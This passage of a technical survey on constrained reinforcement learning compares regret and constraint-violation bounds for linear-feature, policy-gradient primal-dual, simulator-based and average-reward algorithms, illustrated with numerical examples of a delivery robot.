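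With d = H = 10, four actions, γ = 1 and constants set to one, the regret bound guarantees an average loss of at most 1 per episode, a tenth of the maximum, after 4 × 10²³ rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of a tenth of the maximum, the bound of Zhou and colleagues guarantees the same relative loss for planned policies after about 10¹⁴ rounds. Maximum likelihood has the better rate, but it requires the designer to be able to describe the next states.

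Neither count includes every trajectory the agent runs. In each round, MFRLC runs 2H extra trajectories that follow the previous policy for some steps and then take a random action. With H = 10, the regret and violation sums cover 1 of every 21 trajectories, and the other 20 could include uncounted crashes. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the runs that produce their samples.

The MFRLC experiments used a combination lock with image observations, in which a wrong action reduces safety. With six steps, MFRLC came close to the best possible reward within the safety limit, but the four other methods did not. With twelve steps, its reward was only 0.02 out of 1. Instead of the min-max search, the experiments used a neural network that learns to predict next states, so the theorem does not cover them.

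### Constraints as a penalty

Concave utility reinforcement learning maximises a concave function of the occupancy measure, the probability μ_h(s,a) of being in state s and taking action a at step h. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) use Õ(1/ε²) trajectories to find a policy within ε of the best, up to an error that depends on the policy class. They list safety as an application, which raises the question of whether a CMDP is a special case.

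The method handles constraints through a penalty in the objective and gives no separate bound on violation. The penalty must also be nearly separable, meaning that its slope at (s,a) depends on only a few entries of μ_h. A limit on how often a robot enters one street meets this condition, but a penalty on the shortfall in total utility does not, because its slope depends on the whole episode. The method also requires known features, so it does not widen the class of environments.

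Where a penalty applies, a violation bound follows indirectly. If the penalty for missing the limit by v is c·v², a policy within ε of the best penalised objective satisfies c·v² − Y*v ≤ ε, because the miss earns at most Y*v in extra reward. With Y* = 1 and ε = 1, the miss is at most 0.37 for c = 10 and 0.11 for c = 100. A larger c makes the objective steeper, which worsens the learning bound.

### What grows as the class widens

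| What the designer supplies | Regret | Violation | Computation taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact features (soft-max value iteration) | Õ(√K) | Õ(√K), signed | None |
| Kernel, norm bound, safe policy (SOOPER) | O(Γ^(7/2)·√K) | 0 | Planning in a learned model |
| Models of φ and μ (Zhou and colleagues) | Õ(√K) planned, Õ(K^(3/4)) with random actions | The same, signed | Maximum likelihood, planning, state sampling |
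| Candidates for φ only (MFRLC) | Õ(K^(3/4)) | Õ(K^(3/4)), signed | Min-max search |
| Complete class, small Bellman-eluder dimension | No constrained result known | No constrained result known | Optimistic search over the class |

A kernel is the natural choice for a physical system with a few measured quantities and a trusted controller, because the controller keeps the system safe from the first episode and the model's errors are easy to inspect. For images or text, only the low-rank results apply, and they assume that one candidate is exactly right. Adding candidates makes this more likely and requires little extra data, because going from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithm of their number. But the search over candidates has no polynomial-time guarantee for neural networks, and none of these theorems bounds the damage if every candidate is slightly wrong.

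## Policy-gradient primal-dual methods and how many samples they need

Theorems about policy gradients allow for approximation error, unlike those for learned features, and they cover the algorithms closest to those used in practice. The designer chooses a family of policies π_θ, such as neural networks with weights θ. The agent moves θ in the direction that increases reward plus Y times utility, then adjusts the dual variable Y. It needs neither a model of the environment nor an optimism bonus, but the theorems instead assume that its data already cover the situations that matter.

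Most of these results are for infinite-horizon discounted problems, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ the discount factor. In this section, H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible total discounted reward. For example, γ = 0.9 gives H = 10. T is the number of policy updates.

### The natural gradient step

The advantage A(s,a) is the increase in total reward plus Y times total utility when the agent takes action a in state s instead of following its policy there. The gradient of the objective is H times the average of A(s,a)·∇log π_θ(a|s) over the states and actions that the policy visits. Moving θ in the direction of ∇log π_θ(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s.

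The ordinary gradient is slow to revive an action that the policy has almost abandoned. Suppose a delivery robot's soft-max policy takes the main road with probability p. An ordinary gradient step changes the log-odds in proportion to 2p(1 − p), so at p = 0.01 the robot reconsiders about 25 times more slowly than at p = 0.5. The natural gradient removes this factor by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix,

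F(θ) = average of ∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ,

which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the action probabilities.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyse the algorithm NPG-PD, which they had introduced in 2020. Each update consists of

θ ← θ + η₁ F(θ)⁺ ∇L(π_θ, Y),

Y ← Y − η₂( V_g(π_θ) − b ), moved back into the interval [0, 2H/γ] if it leaves it.

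F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when F has no inverse. If the policy has one parameter per state and action, the first line multiplies each action's probability by exp(η₁H·A(s,a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is OPDOP's reweighting step without the bonus or the mixing.

The problem is not convex in θ, so averaging the parameters of two safe policies can produce an unsafe one. In an example from the NPG-PD paper, the agent receives a utility of 1 if it leaves by the right exit in either of two successive states. One policy usually leaves at the first state and another usually leaves at the second, and both achieve an expected utility of 0.92. The policy halfway between their parameters takes the right exit with probability 1/2 in each state and achieves 0.75. The NPG-PD proof therefore works with action probabilities instead of θ, using the same mirror-descent argument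 as for OPDOP.

With exact gradients and one parameter per state and action, the averages over T updates satisfy

reward gap ≤ 7H²/√T and signed violation ≤ (2/γ + 4γ)·H²/√T.

Neither bound contains the number of states or actions. The reward-gap bound does not depend on γ either, because an exact update never lowers V_r + Y·V_g at the current Y, so the policy step η₁ does not have to shrink. For H = 10 and γ = 1, reaching an average reward gap of 1, a tenth of the maximum, takes at most 490,000 updates. The bound for a version with ordinary gradients on the action probabilities falls only like T^(−1/4) and contains the factor SAH⁶. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and constants set to one, that bound gives about 10³⁸ updates for the same accuracy.

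### What the error terms assume away

A policy with far fewer parameters than states cannot represent every behaviour, and the agent has to estimate gradients from samples. Both problems show up in a regression. The natural gradient direction, up to a factor of H, is the vector w that minimises the average of

( A(s,a) − w·∇log π_θ(a|s) )²

over the pairs that the current policy visits. This average is the **compatible function approximation error**. It is zero if the parameters can change the policy in whatever way the advantages call for.

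The **estimation error** ε_est is the extra error of the computed w compared with the best w, and it shrinks with more samples. The **transfer error** ε_bias is the error of the best w on the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. If the robot fits w on side streets, ε_bias measures how badly the best w for those streets predicts advantages on the main road. Assuming that ε_bias is small means assuming that weights fitted to the states and actions the agent visits also predict advantages well on those the optimal policy visits.

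For general smooth policies, the bound on the average reward gap becomes

C·H⁵/√T + (1 + 2/γ)·H²·( √ε_bias + √(κ·H·ε_est) ),

where C depends on γ, log A and the smoothness of the policy class. The transfer term does not shrink with training. For H = 10 and γ = 1, it stays below 1 only if √ε_bias is at most 0.0033, although advantages can be as large as 10.

The constant κ is the **relative condition number**. For policies with linear features φ, it is the largest ratio, over all directions w, of the average of (w·φ)² over the optimal policy's states to its average under ν₀, the starting distribution of the agent's sample runs. It is finite if ν₀ covers every feature direction that the optimal policy uses, so assuming a finite κ avoids the problem of exploration. If ν₀ is chosen so that φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at most 2d for every state-action pair, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under ν₀, then κ is at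 most 2d.

The **distribution mismatch coefficient** is a cruder measure, the largest ratio between the probabilities of a single state-action pair under the two distributions. If the runs start uniformly on a map of a million cells and the optimal policy spends 5% of its time in one depot, the ratio is at least 50,000, even before counting actions. The transfer error is at most H times this coefficient times the error on visited states, so a visited-state error of 10⁻⁶ guarantees only that the transfer error is at most 0.5 in this example. Assuming a small coefficient means assuming that the agent can start its runs almost anywhere worth visiting.

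**Fisher non-degeneracy** requires F(θ) to be at least μ times the identity matrix for some μ > 0 and all θ. Every change in the parameters must then noticeably change the policy, which rules out redundant parameters and policies that become almost deterministic. For a binary choice with probability p, parameterized by its log-odds, F equals p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the choice becomes certain. According to Ding and colleagues, the condition holds for Gaussian policies and some neural ones but not necessarily for a table of soft-max parameters. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that it fails for log-linear policies, which apply a soft-max to a linear score.

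### From ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻² samples

To estimate advantages, the agent runs its policy and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Counting from t = 0, the run includes the reward at step t with probability γ^t, so the undiscounted sum of its rewards is an unbiased estimate of the discounted value. Average-reward methods have no discount factor, so they need other estimators. Estimating an advantage takes two runs from the same state s, one that starts with action a and one that follows the policy from the start. The agent therefore has to return to s, which a simulator allows but a real environment usually does not.

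The number of samples the method needs depends on N, the number of runs per update. Under Fisher non-degeneracy, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√N, so reaching accuracy ε takes about ε⁻² updates with order ε⁻² runs each, or order ε⁻⁴ runs in total. Under weaker assumptions on the policy class, the error shrinks only like N^(−1/4), and the total rises to order ε⁻⁶, as in the original 2020 analysis. These counts and the next one assume that the transfer error is negligible.

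*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) reduces the total to Õ(ε⁻²) with an algorithm called PD-ANPG. The proof separates noise in the estimated direction that averages to zero, which largely cancels over many updates, from systematic bias, which accumulates. If each estimate is off by a random ±1, the average over 10,000 updates is off by about 0.01, but a constant bias of 0.1 stays at 0.1.

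PD-ANPG therefore needs its directions to be accurate only on average. It solves the regression with accelerated stochastic gradient descent, which adds momentum to each step, and averages the second half of the iterates. Because the objective is quadratic, the expected iterates follow the same path the method would take without noise. The error on that path shrinks exponentially with N, so N only has to grow like log(1/ε). The variance of the noise still appears in the bound, but it is multiplied by the policy step size, which is of order 1/√T.

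Most of the improvement probably comes from separating bias from noise, with a smaller contribution from momentum. Mondal and Aggarwal point out that their bound would be ε⁻⁴ if it contained the whole error instead of just the bias. Ordinary gradient descent also converges exponentially on such a quadratic.

The constant multiplying the logarithm depends on the Fisher non-degeneracy constant μ. The bias shrinks like exp(−μN/(40G²)), where N is the number of samples per update and G bounds the length of ∇log π_θ. With G = 1 and μ = 0.01, reducing the bias by a factor of 100 takes about 18,000 samples per update.

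PD-ANPG needs Õ(H⁷/ε²) samples in total, while the lower bound is of order H⁵/ε². The earlier ε⁻⁴ bound is for C-NPG-PDA, an algorithm by Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, who first stated it as H⁶/ε⁴ and corrected it to H⁸/ε⁴ in 2024. The correction matters at moderate accuracy, as the table shows for H = 10 with all other constants and logarithms set to one.

| Method | Samples | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
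| NPG-PD, 2020 analysis | H⁸/ε⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| CRPO | H¹³/ε⁶ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁹ |
| C-NPG-PDA, as first stated | H⁶/ε⁴ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| C-NPG-PDA, corrected | H⁸/ε⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| PD-ANPG | H⁷/ε² | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Lower bound | H⁵/ε² | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |

At ε = 1, the uncorrected formula makes C-NPG-PDA's guarantee look ten times better than PD-ANPG's, but the actual guarantee is ten times worse. PD-ANPG's 10⁷ samples would take about four months to collect at one second per sample.

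CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan proposed in 2021, has no dual variable, so the user does not need γ to set a cap on Y. Before each update, it checks the utility of the current policy. If the utility is at least b minus a small tolerance, the agent takes a gradient step for reward, and otherwise for utility. (The formula in the NPG-PD paper swaps these two cases, but the paper's text describes them correctly.) CRPO's bound has the worst dependence on H in the table, although it improves to H⁷/ε⁴ for policies with one parameter per state and action.

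### Why the last policy needs its own theorem

All the bounds so far are for an average over the T policies, because the individual policies can still oscillate. With natural gradient steps, these oscillations can be very long. Suppose the delivery robot's two routes have the same totals as before, now discounted. With H = 10 and T = 490,000, the step sizes in the NPG-PD theorem are η₁ = 2·log 2 and η₂ = 0.2/√T, about 0.0003.

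At Y = 0, a single update raises the log-odds of the main road by 55. The robot then takes the main road almost every time and misses the threshold by 2, so Y slowly rises. The updates start to favour the side streets when Y passes 1, but the log-odds have reached almost 50,000 and take as long to come down as they took to build up. The robot changes route only when Y reaches 2, after 3,500 updates. It then takes the side streets for another 3,500 updates, until Y is back at 0. The final policy depends on where in this cycle the run stops.

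Deploying the average means drawing at random from all the stored policies. For a network with 10 million weights of 4 bytes each, storing 490,000 copies takes about 20 terabytes. The constraint also holds only on average over the draw. Practitioners usually keep the final policy, for which these theorems give no guarantee.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, obtain a guarantee for the final policy by adding

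τ·( entropy of the policy + Y²/2 )

to the Lagrangian. The entropy term rewards randomness, so each Y has one best policy, which changes smoothly with Y. The quadratic term shrinks Y a little in every update. Together they damp the cycle. If the entropy counts only at the first junction and τ = 0.1, the robot settles at a probability of 0.525 for the main road. It then delivers 8.1 parcels and saves 7.9 units. The remaining violation equals τY, and aiming for 8.1 units instead of 8 removes it.

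This method, RPG-PD, needs about ε⁻⁶ updates. The analysis sets τ to order ε² and the step size to order ε⁴, and each update reduces the distance to the regularised solution by a fraction equal to their product, which is of order ε⁶. After that many updates, every policy is within ε of the best reward and misses the threshold by at most ε, which a bound on the average cannot ensure. With approximate policies, the errors ε_bias and ε_est add terms of √ε_bias/τ and √ε_est/τ to the distance. These terms must stay below ε², so both errors must be at most of order ε⁸.

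A second algorithm in the same paper, OPG-PD, uses the previous gradient as a prediction of the next one and needs no regularisation. Its distance to the solution shrinks by a constant fraction per update, so the number of updates needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. That fraction can be tiny, however. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, 4 actions, H = 10, γ = 1, and some policy that can stay in one state almost all the time, the formula gives a fraction of about 10⁻³⁹ if its one unspecified constant is set to one. The theorem also requires every state to be a possible starting state.

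Results in a small experiment were much better than this bound. RPG-PD's oscillations died out, and OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. Both met the constraint at the end, while NPG-PD's last policy violated it.

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, apply the same regularisation to general parameterised policies. Their algorithm, PDR-ANPG, needs Õ(ε⁻⁴) samples if the policy class is complete, compared with ε⁻⁷ for the best earlier method. With an incomplete class, the final policy's error is of order ε + ε_bias^(1/6). An ε_bias of 10⁻⁶ contributes about 0.1 to this error, a hundred times the √ε_bias term in the average bounds. They also state a faster rate, Õ(ε⁻²), for incomplete classes when ε is below ε_bias^(1/6). In that range the approximation error dominates, so extra samples reduce the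 total error by at most a factor of two.

The fastest guarantee without strong coverage assumptions dates from October 2026. Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which computes the best entropy-regularised policy for the current Y almost exactly and then moves Y along the resulting shortfall. Computing a new policy from scratch for every Y is expensive. They show that a few natural gradient steps from the previous policy are enough, because a small change in Y moves the target only slightly. With k steps per update of Y, the number of gradient evaluations is

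Õ( ε^−(2 + 3/2ᵏ) ),

which is ε^(−3.5) for one step, ε^(−2.75) for two and approaches ε⁻² as k grows. The agent has to solve the first problem accurately, so that it begins close to its target. The result allows several constraints, and it does not require the agent to start in every state with positive probability, as many earlier theorems do.

| Method | Policies | Gradient evaluations | Allowed ε_bias | Allowed ε_bias at ε = 0.1 |
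|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | Log-linear | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| PDR-ANPG | General, Fisher non-degenerate | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Lu and colleagues, one step | Log-linear | ε^(−3.5) | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. It counts gradient evaluations, not samples, and estimating each gradient takes additional runs.

A designer controlling motors or steering may want a deterministic policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains a stochastic policy, removes the randomness after training, and proves last-iterate guarantees for the resulting deterministic policy. D-PGPD, an earlier method that learns deterministic policies directly, needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ samples. A deterministic policy can earn less reward, since the best policy under a constraint may have to be stochastic.

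### With a simulator or a fixed dataset

If a simulator can sample the next state for any state and action, the agent can choose data that cover the features and does not need to explore. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, 2025) do this for linear MDPs. They select a core set of about d state-action pairs such that φᵀG⁻¹φ is at most 2d for every state-action pair, where G is a weighted average of φφᵀ over the core set. In the depot example, where d = 3, three routes that each lead almost surely to a different depot would form such a set.

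The agent samples each of these pairs N times and stores the results. It then runs a primal-dual loop on the stored data. In each iteration, it computes a near-optimal policy for reward plus the current Y times utility, estimates that policy's utility and adjusts Y. The loop needs no new samples, however many iterations it runs. If the errors of the planner and the evaluator are at most f, the final mixture loses at most 4f in reward and misses the threshold by at most 6f.

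To allow no violation, the agent aims for b + 4f, and the loss in reward rises to 16fH/γ. The resulting numbers of samples are

Õ( d²H⁴/ε² ) if small violations are acceptable, and Õ( d²H⁶/(ε²γ²) ) if none is.

With d = H = 10, ε = 1 and γ = 1, these figures are one million and 100 million. The formula for soft-max value iteration, which has to explore, gives about 10 million episodes of ten steps, roughly 100 times as many transitions as the first figure. The dependence on d and ε is nearly optimal. However, the output is again a mixture, which under the theorem contains 1.4 million policies for an accuracy of 1.

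Many simulators can save and reload a state but cannot construct one, so they can return only to states they have already visited. Planning with such a simulator is called local planning, and it is enough for the advantage estimates above. A further relaxation is to assume only that the action values of every policy are linear in known features. Linear MDPs have this property, but an environment can have it without linear transitions. Tian and colleagues (2024) study local planning under this assumption for constrained problems in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*.

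With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot collect more data. If the distribution of the data replaces ν₀, the relative condition number κ measures whether the data cover the feature directions that the best policy uses. Data from a robot that drove only on side streets may be enough to learn about the main road if the two differ only in slope and traffic, and both varied on the side streets. If the main road has a feature of its own, κ is infinite, and no amount of such data can show whether the coin toss is the best policy. Learning from a fixed dataset is the only setting here in which training adds no violations, although collecting the data may have caused some.

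### Violations while the agent collects its samples

None of these theorems limits the harm done during training. The average bounds let safe policies offset the violations of unsafe ones, and the last-iterate results limit the violation only after a burn-in, which lasts about ε⁻⁶ updates for RPG-PD. Training with a stricter threshold b + δ can bring the final policy's violation to zero, but the policies run before it can still violate the constraint.

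Sampling adds risks that the sums don't count. In NPG-PD, the runs that estimate advantages start from ν₀, which must cover the relevant states and actions, so a run may start with the robot on a steep ramp and the motor at full power. PDR-ANPG tries every available action once in each sampled state, including those its policy has learnt to avoid. The simulator method chooses its core set without regard to the constraint. On hardware, these methods need a separate safeguard during training, such as the tested policies of OPSE-LCMDP or the certified actions of a per-step method. The guarantees above do not cover such combinations.

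## Learning without episodes: average-reward problems

Discounted methods give later rewards less weight, and episodic methods start again every H steps. Some tasks suit neither. A sensor decides all year round when to transmit, and a delivery robot that works day and night has no reason to value this week's parcels above next month's. For such tasks the usual objective is the long-run average reward per step,

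J_r(π) = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[ r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_T,a_T) ],

and the constraint is J_g(π) ≥ b, where J_g is the same average for utility and b lies between 0 and 1. Regret is the sum of J_r(π*) − r(s_t,a_t) over T steps, and signed violation is the sum of b − g(s_t,a_t). The Slater constant γ is now a margin per step, so it is at most 1.

A limit on the discounted average cannot replace a limit on the long-run average. If the robot saves one unit of energy in each of its first 50 steps and nothing afterwards, its discounted average saving is 0.995 for a discount factor of 0.9, but its long-run average saving is 0.

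### No last step to plan from

Episodic algorithms compute values backwards from the last step, after which there is nothing left to collect. Without a last step, the values of a policy have to solve an equation instead:

J + q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ v(s′) ],

where v(s) is the average of q(s,a) over the policy's actions. The bias function v compares starting states: v(s) − v(s′) is the extra total reward from starting in s instead of s′. Its span, sp(v), is the largest value minus the smallest, and it takes over the role of H in many bounds.

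Both J and v are unknown, and v appears on both sides of the equation. In a discounted problem, the agent can start with any guess for v and substitute it repeatedly, because each round shrinks the error by the discount factor. Hong, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, point out that average-reward problems lack this property, which makes algorithms hard to design.

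### Ergodic, unichain and weakly communicating problems

The guarantees also depend on how the agent can move between states. Three assumptions are common, from strongest to weakest:

- **Ergodic.** Every policy keeps visiting every state, at irregular intervals. For example, a dispatcher sends the robot to a random one of two districts after each job, whatever the robot does.
- **Unichain.** Every policy ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, but the group may differ between policies. For example, the robot returns to the depot after each delivery and then chooses a district. If it always chooses the west, it never sees the east, but every policy keeps returning to the depot.
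- **Weakly communicating.** Some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. For example, the robot can stay in either district forever or cross a bridge between them. If it never crosses, its average depends on where it starts.

If the bridge were a one-way gate, a single wrong crossing could cost the robot reward forever, and no algorithm could guarantee sublinear regret.

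Even a weakly communicating problem may have no best policy among stationary ones, which depend only on the current state. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives an example that fits the bridge. Each step spent in the west saves one unit of energy, each step spent in the east delivers one parcel, and a crossing earns neither. The robot must save an average of 1/2 unit per step. If it leaves the west with probability 0.1 and the east with probability 0.125, it meets this requirement exactly and delivers 0.39 parcels per step. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0102, it delivers 0.49. Crossing less often always increases deliveries, so the average can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 but never reach it. The span grows from 3.9 parcels in the first case to 49 in the second, because a robot that starts on the wrong side stays there longer.

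### Linear features: one inefficient and two efficient algorithms

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, gave the first guarantees for linear CMDPs in this setting. They assume that a best stationary policy exists and that its averages are the same from every starting state.

Their first algorithm achieves Õ(√(d³T)) for both regret and signed violation, multiplied by the span for reward or utility, respectively. It optimizes jointly over the weights of both bias functions, an error allowance for each, the average reward and utility, and the policy, choosing the combination with the highest average reward that meets the limit and fits the data. The regression targets contain the bias function, so the weights appear on both sides of the equations, multiplied by the action probabilities. The algorithm solves this problem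 only about d·log T times, but no efficient method is known for solving it even once. The theorem also requires the best policy to be a soft-max of a linear score, which keeps the covering number small.

The second algorithm avoids the equations by cutting the run into artificial episodes of length H and applying soft-max value iteration. The robot isn't reset between episodes. Over H steps, a policy's expected total differs from H times its average by at most the span. Ignoring the span, the cuts therefore cost about T/H in total, while learning costs about H√(d³T). The two are equal at H = T^(1/4)/d^(3/4), which gives

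Regret(T), Signed violation(T) = Õ( (dT)^(3/4) ).

The algorithm also has to lower the limit slightly in each episode, because the best policy may fall short of the original limit by up to its span over H steps.

A third algorithm is efficient and achieves √T, but it needs two strong assumptions. Under every policy, the influence of the starting state must fade at a uniform rate, and every policy must explore all feature directions. With one feature per state-action pair, a deterministic policy violates the second condition because it never tries the other actions. Ghosh and colleagues say that one known exploratory policy is enough for a modified version. Under the two assumptions, the algorithm can also reduce the total signed violation to zero for long enough runs.

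### Strong duality without a linear program

Primal-dual methods need strong duality, which follows from linear programming in unichain problems. A policy corresponds to a list of long-run frequencies, one for each state-action pair. The frequencies that satisfy the balance equations, which require the robot to enter each state as often as it leaves, form a convex region with flat sides.

For weakly communicating problems, stationary policies cannot produce every point of that region, and the set they can produce may not be convex. For example, spending half the time in the west and half in the east without ever crossing satisfies the balance equations, but no stationary policy can do it.

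Yu, Baek and Lee still prove strong duality for finite state and action spaces. Stationary policies achieve every interior point and every corner, missing only some other boundary points. The interior points come arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum, so the best value is the same as in the linear program. The dual problem is also the same, because for any fixed multiplier Y the Lagrangian is largest at a corner. In the bridge example, the multiplier is 1, and the Lagrangian is 1/2 both for staying in the west and for staying in the east.

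### Clipping the values to reach T^(2/3)

The same paper's algorithm, PD-LSCVI-UCB, also cuts time into episodes, but it uses the span to limit the range of its value estimates. Let ζ = sp(v_r) + (2/γ)·sp(v_g), where both spans are for the best policy. Within an episode, that policy's combined value varies by at most 2ζ between states, so the algorithm clips every estimate that exceeds the smallest one by more than 2ζ. The estimates remain optimistic, but their range and the learning error no longer grow with H.

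In PD-LSCVI-UCB, the agent takes the action with the highest composite score. This greedy rule failed in soft-max value iteration because that algorithm needed a separate estimate of V_g to update Y. PD-LSCVI-UCB instead updates Y with the utility the agent collected in the episode, so the covering argument involves only the composite value, which is a maximum over actions.

Two costs still depend on H. Cutting costs ζT/H, and the changing price costs (2/γ)√(HT), because one episode can move the shortfall by up to H. Setting H = T^(1/3) makes both of order T^(2/3), and the bound is

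Regret(T) = Õ( (ζ + 2/γ)·T^(2/3) + (ζ + 1)( √(d³T) + d²T^(1/3) ) ).

The signed violation has the same rate. The proof, like OPDOP's, uses the strong duality theorem to bound how much extra reward the agent can earn by breaking the constraint.

The better rate helps only if the margin γ is large enough. Suppose d = 10, both spans are 3, and the target is an average regret of 0.1 per step, with constants and logarithms set to one. The (dT)^(3/4) algorithm needs about 2.6 billion steps. PD-LSCVI-UCB needs 100 million if γ = 0.5, but 2.8 billion if γ = 0.1. The computationally inefficient √(d³T) algorithm would need about 900,000. At one step per second, 900,000 steps take about ten days, while billions of steps take decades.

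PD-LSCVI-UCB also needs more information in advance, since the user must supply γ and both spans. Its bound does not depend on the number of states, but its running time does, because clipping requires the smallest value over all states. An existing algorithm for the unconstrained problem takes the minimum over visited states only. Its proof is hard to extend to the constrained problem because every change in Y also changes the values.

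### Putting the shortfall into the state

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, remove the changing price. Their algorithm, SA-CVI-UCB, adds the running shortfall z to the state. After each step, z rises by b − g(s,a), rounded to a grid of spacing 1/√T. The agent then maximises the reshaped reward

r(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the new shortfall and Φ is a Huber potential, which is quadratic at first and then linear:

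- Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0;
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W;
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z > W.

Here Λ = 2/γ and W = √T. The slope of Φ acts as the Lagrange multiplier. For γ = 0.1 and a million steps, it is 0 when the robot has no shortfall, 2 at a shortfall of 100 units, and 20 from 1,000 units upwards. The multiplier varies, but it is a fixed function of the state, so the agent faces one unconstrained problem throughout. If the utility function is known, as the paper assumes, the agent knows how z evolves and does not have to learn it. The exponential potential in the adaptive FTRL algorithm would not work here because its slope is unbounded, so the reward per step could become enormous. The paper discloses that generative AI tools helped find the Huber construction.

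The √T argument has three steps.

1. **The best policy loses little per episode.** The algorithm again uses episodes, now with H = √T. If the shortfall changes by x during an episode, Φ rises by at most its current slope times x, plus Λx²/(2W). Under π*, the average of x is at most the span of the utility bias, and the average of x² is only of order H because random fluctuations partly cancel. With W = H, the expected loss per episode is therefore bounded by a constant C that does not grow with T. Over √T episodes this adds up to C√T. In PD-LSCVI-UCB, the corresponding term involves the agent's own shortfall, whose square can be as large as H².
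2. **The potential telescopes.** The values Φ(z) − Φ(z′) cancel from step to step, so the total reshaped reward is the total reward minus the final potential. Optimistic planning with clipped values keeps the learning error at order √T. Together,

   Regret(T) + Φ(z_{T+1}) ≤ Õ(√T).

Since Φ is never negative, this bounds the regret. By strong duality, regret is at least −Y*·z_{T+1}, up to order √T, so Φ(z_{T+1}) − Y*·z_{T+1} is at most Õ(√T). Because Φ(z) is at least Λ(z − W/2) and Λ − Y* is at least 1/γ, the final shortfall is of order √T.

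The theorem covers only finite state spaces, with regret

Õ( ( sp(v_r) + (sp(v_g) + sp(v_g)² + 1)/γ ) · S²A·√T ).

It is the first efficient algorithm with a √T rate for weakly communicating problems, but the factor S²A is large. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, spans of 3 and γ = 0.1, it needs 3 × 10¹⁹ steps to reach an average regret of 0.1, according to the formula. PD-LSCVI-UCB with one feature per state-action pair needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, despite its slower rate.

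With linear features, the state-augmentation method's guarantee weakens to order T^(2/3). The next shortfall depends on the action, so the value at one z involves a separate weight vector for every shortfall reachable in one step. A grid of spacing Δ has up to 2/Δ of these, and the bonuses grow to d^(3/2)·√(T/Δ). A coarser grid shrinks the bonuses but increases the rounding error, which is about ΔT/γ, and the best compromise is Δ of order T^(−1/3). If the utility takes only two values, such as 0 and 1, only two shortfalls are reachable and the problem would probably disappear, but the paper does not cover this case.

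In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps on an eight-state chain, SA-CVI-UCB had lower regret and violation than PD-LSCVI-UCB, and the violation of the (dT)^(3/4) algorithm grew linearly. All three ran with simplified bonuses. The experiment compares the algorithms' designs but does not test the theorems. Regret cannot exceed 32,000, while the regret bounds for SA-CVI-UCB and PD-LSCVI-UCB exceed 100,000 even with constants and logarithms set to one.

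### General policies

For neural networks and other parameterised policies, Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, proved the first sublinear bounds, under ergodicity. Their agent learns from a single unbroken run, without a simulator. To estimate the advantage of an action in state s, it looks through its recent history for visits to s, adds up what followed each visit and compares the actions it took there. The visits must lie far enough apart to be almost independent. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the policy and updates Y. The expected regret is at most

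T·√ε_bias + Õ(T^(4/5)),

where ε_bias is the transfer error from the discounted theory. The violation has the same form. The first term is a permanent loss: if ε_bias is 10⁻⁴, the bound allows a loss of 0.01 per step forever.

The assumptions include the Slater condition, Fisher non-degeneracy, and known mixing and hitting times. The mixing time is how long it takes, under any policy, for the starting state to have little effect on the current state. The hitting time is 1 divided by the smallest long-run frequency of any state under any policy, so it is at least the number of states. In a run of T steps, the agent waits 16 × hitting time × mixing time × T^(2/5)·(log T)² steps between updates. On a map of a million cells with a mixing time of 10, the run must exceed 10¹⁹ steps to reach the first update. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of states even when the policy has few parameters.

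Later work improves the rate with actor-critic methods, in which a second learned function, the critic, estimates values for the policy update. In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues obtain an average reward gap and violation of Õ(1/√T) if the agent knows the mixing time.

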